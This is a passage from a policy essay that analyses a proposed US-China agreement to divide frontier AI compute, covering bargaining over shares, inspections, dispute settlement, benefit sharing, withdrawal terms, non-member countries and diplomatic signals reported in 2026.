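Each year, a schedule could give China 80% of the share it expected to have that year, starting at 9.6% and ending at 38.4%, and China's average would still be 24%. But the American share would average only 69% in the last five years, so if Americans still believed they could have had 90%, they, rather than China, would have reason to leave. The deal would also prevent anyone from seeing how the race would have gone, which would have been the best evidence about who was right.

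China may not think it needs a deal. American models are perhaps eight months ahead, but China leads in electricity generation, batteries, robots and much else, and its leaders may doubt that eight months will be decisive. Plan A's defenders concede that China would want a deal less if it were catching up, but point out that the United States would then want one more. The two countries' interest in a deal may therefore peak at different times.

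A country could avoid the bargaining by slowing down on its own. *America First* considers the argument that the United States could do this because no other country can produce a frontier model. If American progress fell to half its present speed while China's stayed the same, an eight-month lead would last 16 months. That might allow time for some safety research, but the United States would end up in a weaker bargaining position.

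### The political case against Plan A

Friedman argues that Plan A wrongly assumes the United States and China would keep a bargain because they share an interest. Access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up would attract China, but these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. According to Friedman, Plan A's own analysis gives the agreement a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

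Even perfect inspections would not give a country a reason to go on accepting its share, since they would only show whether it was keeping to it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a good case that inspectors working inside data centers and laboratories could make large unapproved training runs extremely difficult to hide. Friedman is more skeptical about Plan A's goal of covering about 99% of the world's compute, since many of the necessary systems do not exist yet.

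Other critics object that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. Plan A explains how each power could monitor the other's compute and, as a last resort, destroy it, but says much less about who decides whether a particular use is allowed. Two parties cannot outvote each other, and neither would want a third country to have the deciding vote. The outcome of a dispute over a recount of chips could therefore depend on which power was more willing to wreck both economies.

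Plan A's defenders reply that they considered adding more structure and decided against it. They think published research and mutual vulnerability would be a large improvement even if governments had to work out the rest as they went, and they invite better designs. The critics answer that the missing structure makes the deal harder to sign. A leader would accept a definite new danger, a rival able to cripple the economy, to reduce one that is still uncertain. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had become dangerous. The critics' point seems right to me for any quota, since governments need to know who will settle disputes over the count before they agree to take part.

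The other objection is that governments may be unable to impose a split at home. Friedman thinks Plan A assumes each country has the other's strengths. Friedman notes that private companies own American laboratories and data centers, Congress controls legislation and spending, courts hear property claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. China can direct its companies more easily, but is badly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work.

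The property claims alone could be expensive. A tenth of American AI compute is at least 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or about $30 billion worth of chips at $25,000 each. If a treaty made companies switch off those chips and courts required compensation, Congress would have to appropriate the money. Limiting new purchases would be much easier, which favors making a deal before companies build more.

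### Where Washington and Beijing stand

The American proposal to pace frontier AI met immediate opposition. Hsiao (2026), in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because America must stay ahead of China. The same weekend, President Xi used a summit in New Delhi to promote a China-led open-source AI network for developing countries. The executive who had proposed pacing conceded that a verifiable limit between the two powers might not be achievable.

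The United States and China have found it easier to agree on warnings. On September 21, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported a proposal for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, they said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, noted that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

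Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports his view that American laboratories must keep their lead because that lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

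None of these agreements limits anyone's compute. An incident channel is useful whatever share each country has, which is probably why it was easier to negotiate. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) contrasts Trump's public rejection of guardrails with the private talks, so public statements may understate what officials would consider. Still, a government that describes its lead as a defense is not close to discussing a ratio that would let its rival catch up.

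### Paying for consent

A country might accept less compute if it got something else in return. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that leading countries could share: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. It also identifies three motives: economic development, technological self-determination and geopolitical advantage.

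Under a cap, a large holder that shares chips gives up part of its own budget. Giving others access to its models usually takes much less compute, and giving them money takes none. In the earlier example of equal shares, a budget of 20 million H100-equivalents gave each person on Earth about two million tokens a day. Giving each Nigerian 100,000 tokens a day would take about 29,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed, a twentieth of Nigeria's equal share.

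A government that mainly wants economic growth might accept this, but one that wants self-determination would not, because it still couldn't train its own models and the supplier could cut it off. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading countries might break their promises once recipients relied on them, leaving the recipients more vulnerable than before. Suppliers could also attach conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models. An independent fund that had already received several years of payments would protect recipients better than a promise of future access.

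Leading countries may be willing to pay other countries to join a safety agreement. Dennis and colleagues suggest making benefits conditional on membership, and compare this to Atoms for Peace, the American program that promoted civilian nuclear technology. The total cost would again depend on the number of recipients. Suppose staying outside is worth $3 billion a year to a country and costs the members $10 billion in added risk. Any payment between those figures leaves both sides better off. But if the members budget for five such countries and 15 appear, the minimum bill rises from $15 billion to $45 billion. Some governments might also announce data centers only to be paid not to build them.

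Sharing with a rival is riskier. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which shared technology narrows the gap and encourages the trailing country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Plan A's defenders expect publishing all research to discourage a race, since nobody could gain a private advantage by finding better algorithms. Their argument depends on the compute caps holding, because if the deal collapsed, both countries would have the algorithms and could race to build more chips.

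Trade concessions are a more familiar form of payment, but those now under discussion are small. The two governments' proposed tariff cuts cover about $30 billion of imports in each direction. Cutting tariffs on that amount by ten percentage points would save about $3 billion a year, a tenth of what the idle American chips in the earlier example cost. Relaxing chip controls might be worth more to China, though Bessent said, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200s they can buy under license. If China prefers to build its own industry, access to American chips may not persuade it to accept much restraint.

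### Review dates and ways out

Friedman recommends starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections, concessions that governments can reverse, and withdrawal periods. For a compute split, the two countries might first cap only new data centers above a certain size and review their shares after two years. Neither country would have to predict the whole decade, so their disagreement about China's growth would matter less.

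Each review would also be a new chance to bargain, and both countries would have reason to build up their holdings before it. A formula agreed in advance would reduce this problem. For example, the shares might move by up to two percentage points a year toward the blend of pre-deal holdings and population described above. The countries would then need to negotiate only if one of them wanted to depart from the formula.

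The notice period for withdrawal has to be long enough for the other side to respond. Japan had to give two years' notice to leave the Washington Naval Treaty. World compute would grow about elevenfold in two years at its recent rate, so a country bound for that long could fall disastrously behind outsiders. A notice period of three to six months might be more acceptable, but would leave little time for talks. Reversible concessions involve a similar tradeoff. A company that stores its surplus chips under seal loses less than one that destroys them, but it can also restart them within days.

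### Countries outside the deal

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty does not bind a state that has not consented to it. The two powers could still pressure outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, but they would need help from chip suppliers such as Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Friedman expects such countries to ask for exemptions, security guarantees and industrial benefits.

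Taiwan is an especially awkward case because China would refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The southern bluefin tuna commission dealt with this by admitting Taiwan as a "fishing entity". A compute treaty might admit it as a chip-producing economy, although Taiwan would have far more to bargain with than it did over tuna.

Outsiders can quickly undo a split. Suppose the United States and China are the only members, and they hold 16.4 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents while everyone else holds 3.6 million. If the outsiders' compute doubles every year, they will have 14.4 million after two years. The two members would then have to cut their compute by about two thirds to keep the world total at 20 million. If they kept what they had, the total would rise to 30.8 million. After another year, the outsiders alone would have 28.8 million, more than the original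 world total.

Mistakes in the first count have a similar effect. If inspectors missed a million H100-equivalents in other countries, the members would have to give up 6% of their own compute once somebody found the missing chips. The members would also need a rule for compute they place abroad. According to Asia Times (2026), China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, in July 2026. Unless chips in those countries counted against whoever controlled them, China could expand through its partners, and American cloud companies could do the same through theirs.

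It would therefore be sensible to set the terms for new members in the first agreement. The treaty could promise each newcomer a share, set by a published formula and taken from existing members in proportion to their holdings. To discourage countries from building up compute before they join, as some did with fishing before joining tuna agreements, the formula could ignore chips acquired after the deal and reduce the share of any country that waited more than two years to join. Countries with almost no compute could be exempt from the reduction.

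The penalty would probably work best against countries whose cooperation the members need least. If a late applicant had several million chips, the members would need its cooperation and might waive the rule, as Britain in effect did for Germany in 1935. Outsiders also have no assurance that two powers will keep the terms of their deal that protect outsiders. Critics of Plan A worry that the governments running it could drop such terms and share the power among themselves. Its defenders reply that published research would help more countries build advanced AI, so power would still be less concentrated than without a deal. That research would help a country without chips build advanced AI only if the country could buy some.

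### Evidence to watch for

The clearest sign of progress would be an exchange of compute declarations, because the two governments have little reason to count chips together unless they are considering a limit. Other signs would be American officials naming a ratio they would accept, or offering to relax export controls in return for inspections. A law that let the US government cap compute would make its promises more believable. Talks with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would suggest that the two governments planned to do more than issue a statement.

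A serious AI incident could also make a deal more likely, depending on the lesson each government drew from it. In the example above, each had to put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. But if an accident raised the American estimate to 30% and left China's at 5%, their minimum shares would be 63% and 28.5%, which would make a deal possible even though China was hardly worried. If each government instead concluded that the other's AI was the danger, both might try harder to win.

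Agreement would look much less likely if China made enough advanced chips to supply itself and other countries, because the United States and its allies could then no longer use export controls to limit outsiders' access to chips. It would also be a bad sign if the incident channel went unused during a real emergency. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the main unfinished business is tariffs. A tariff deal there would improve relations but would be little evidence of whether either country would accept a smaller share of compute.
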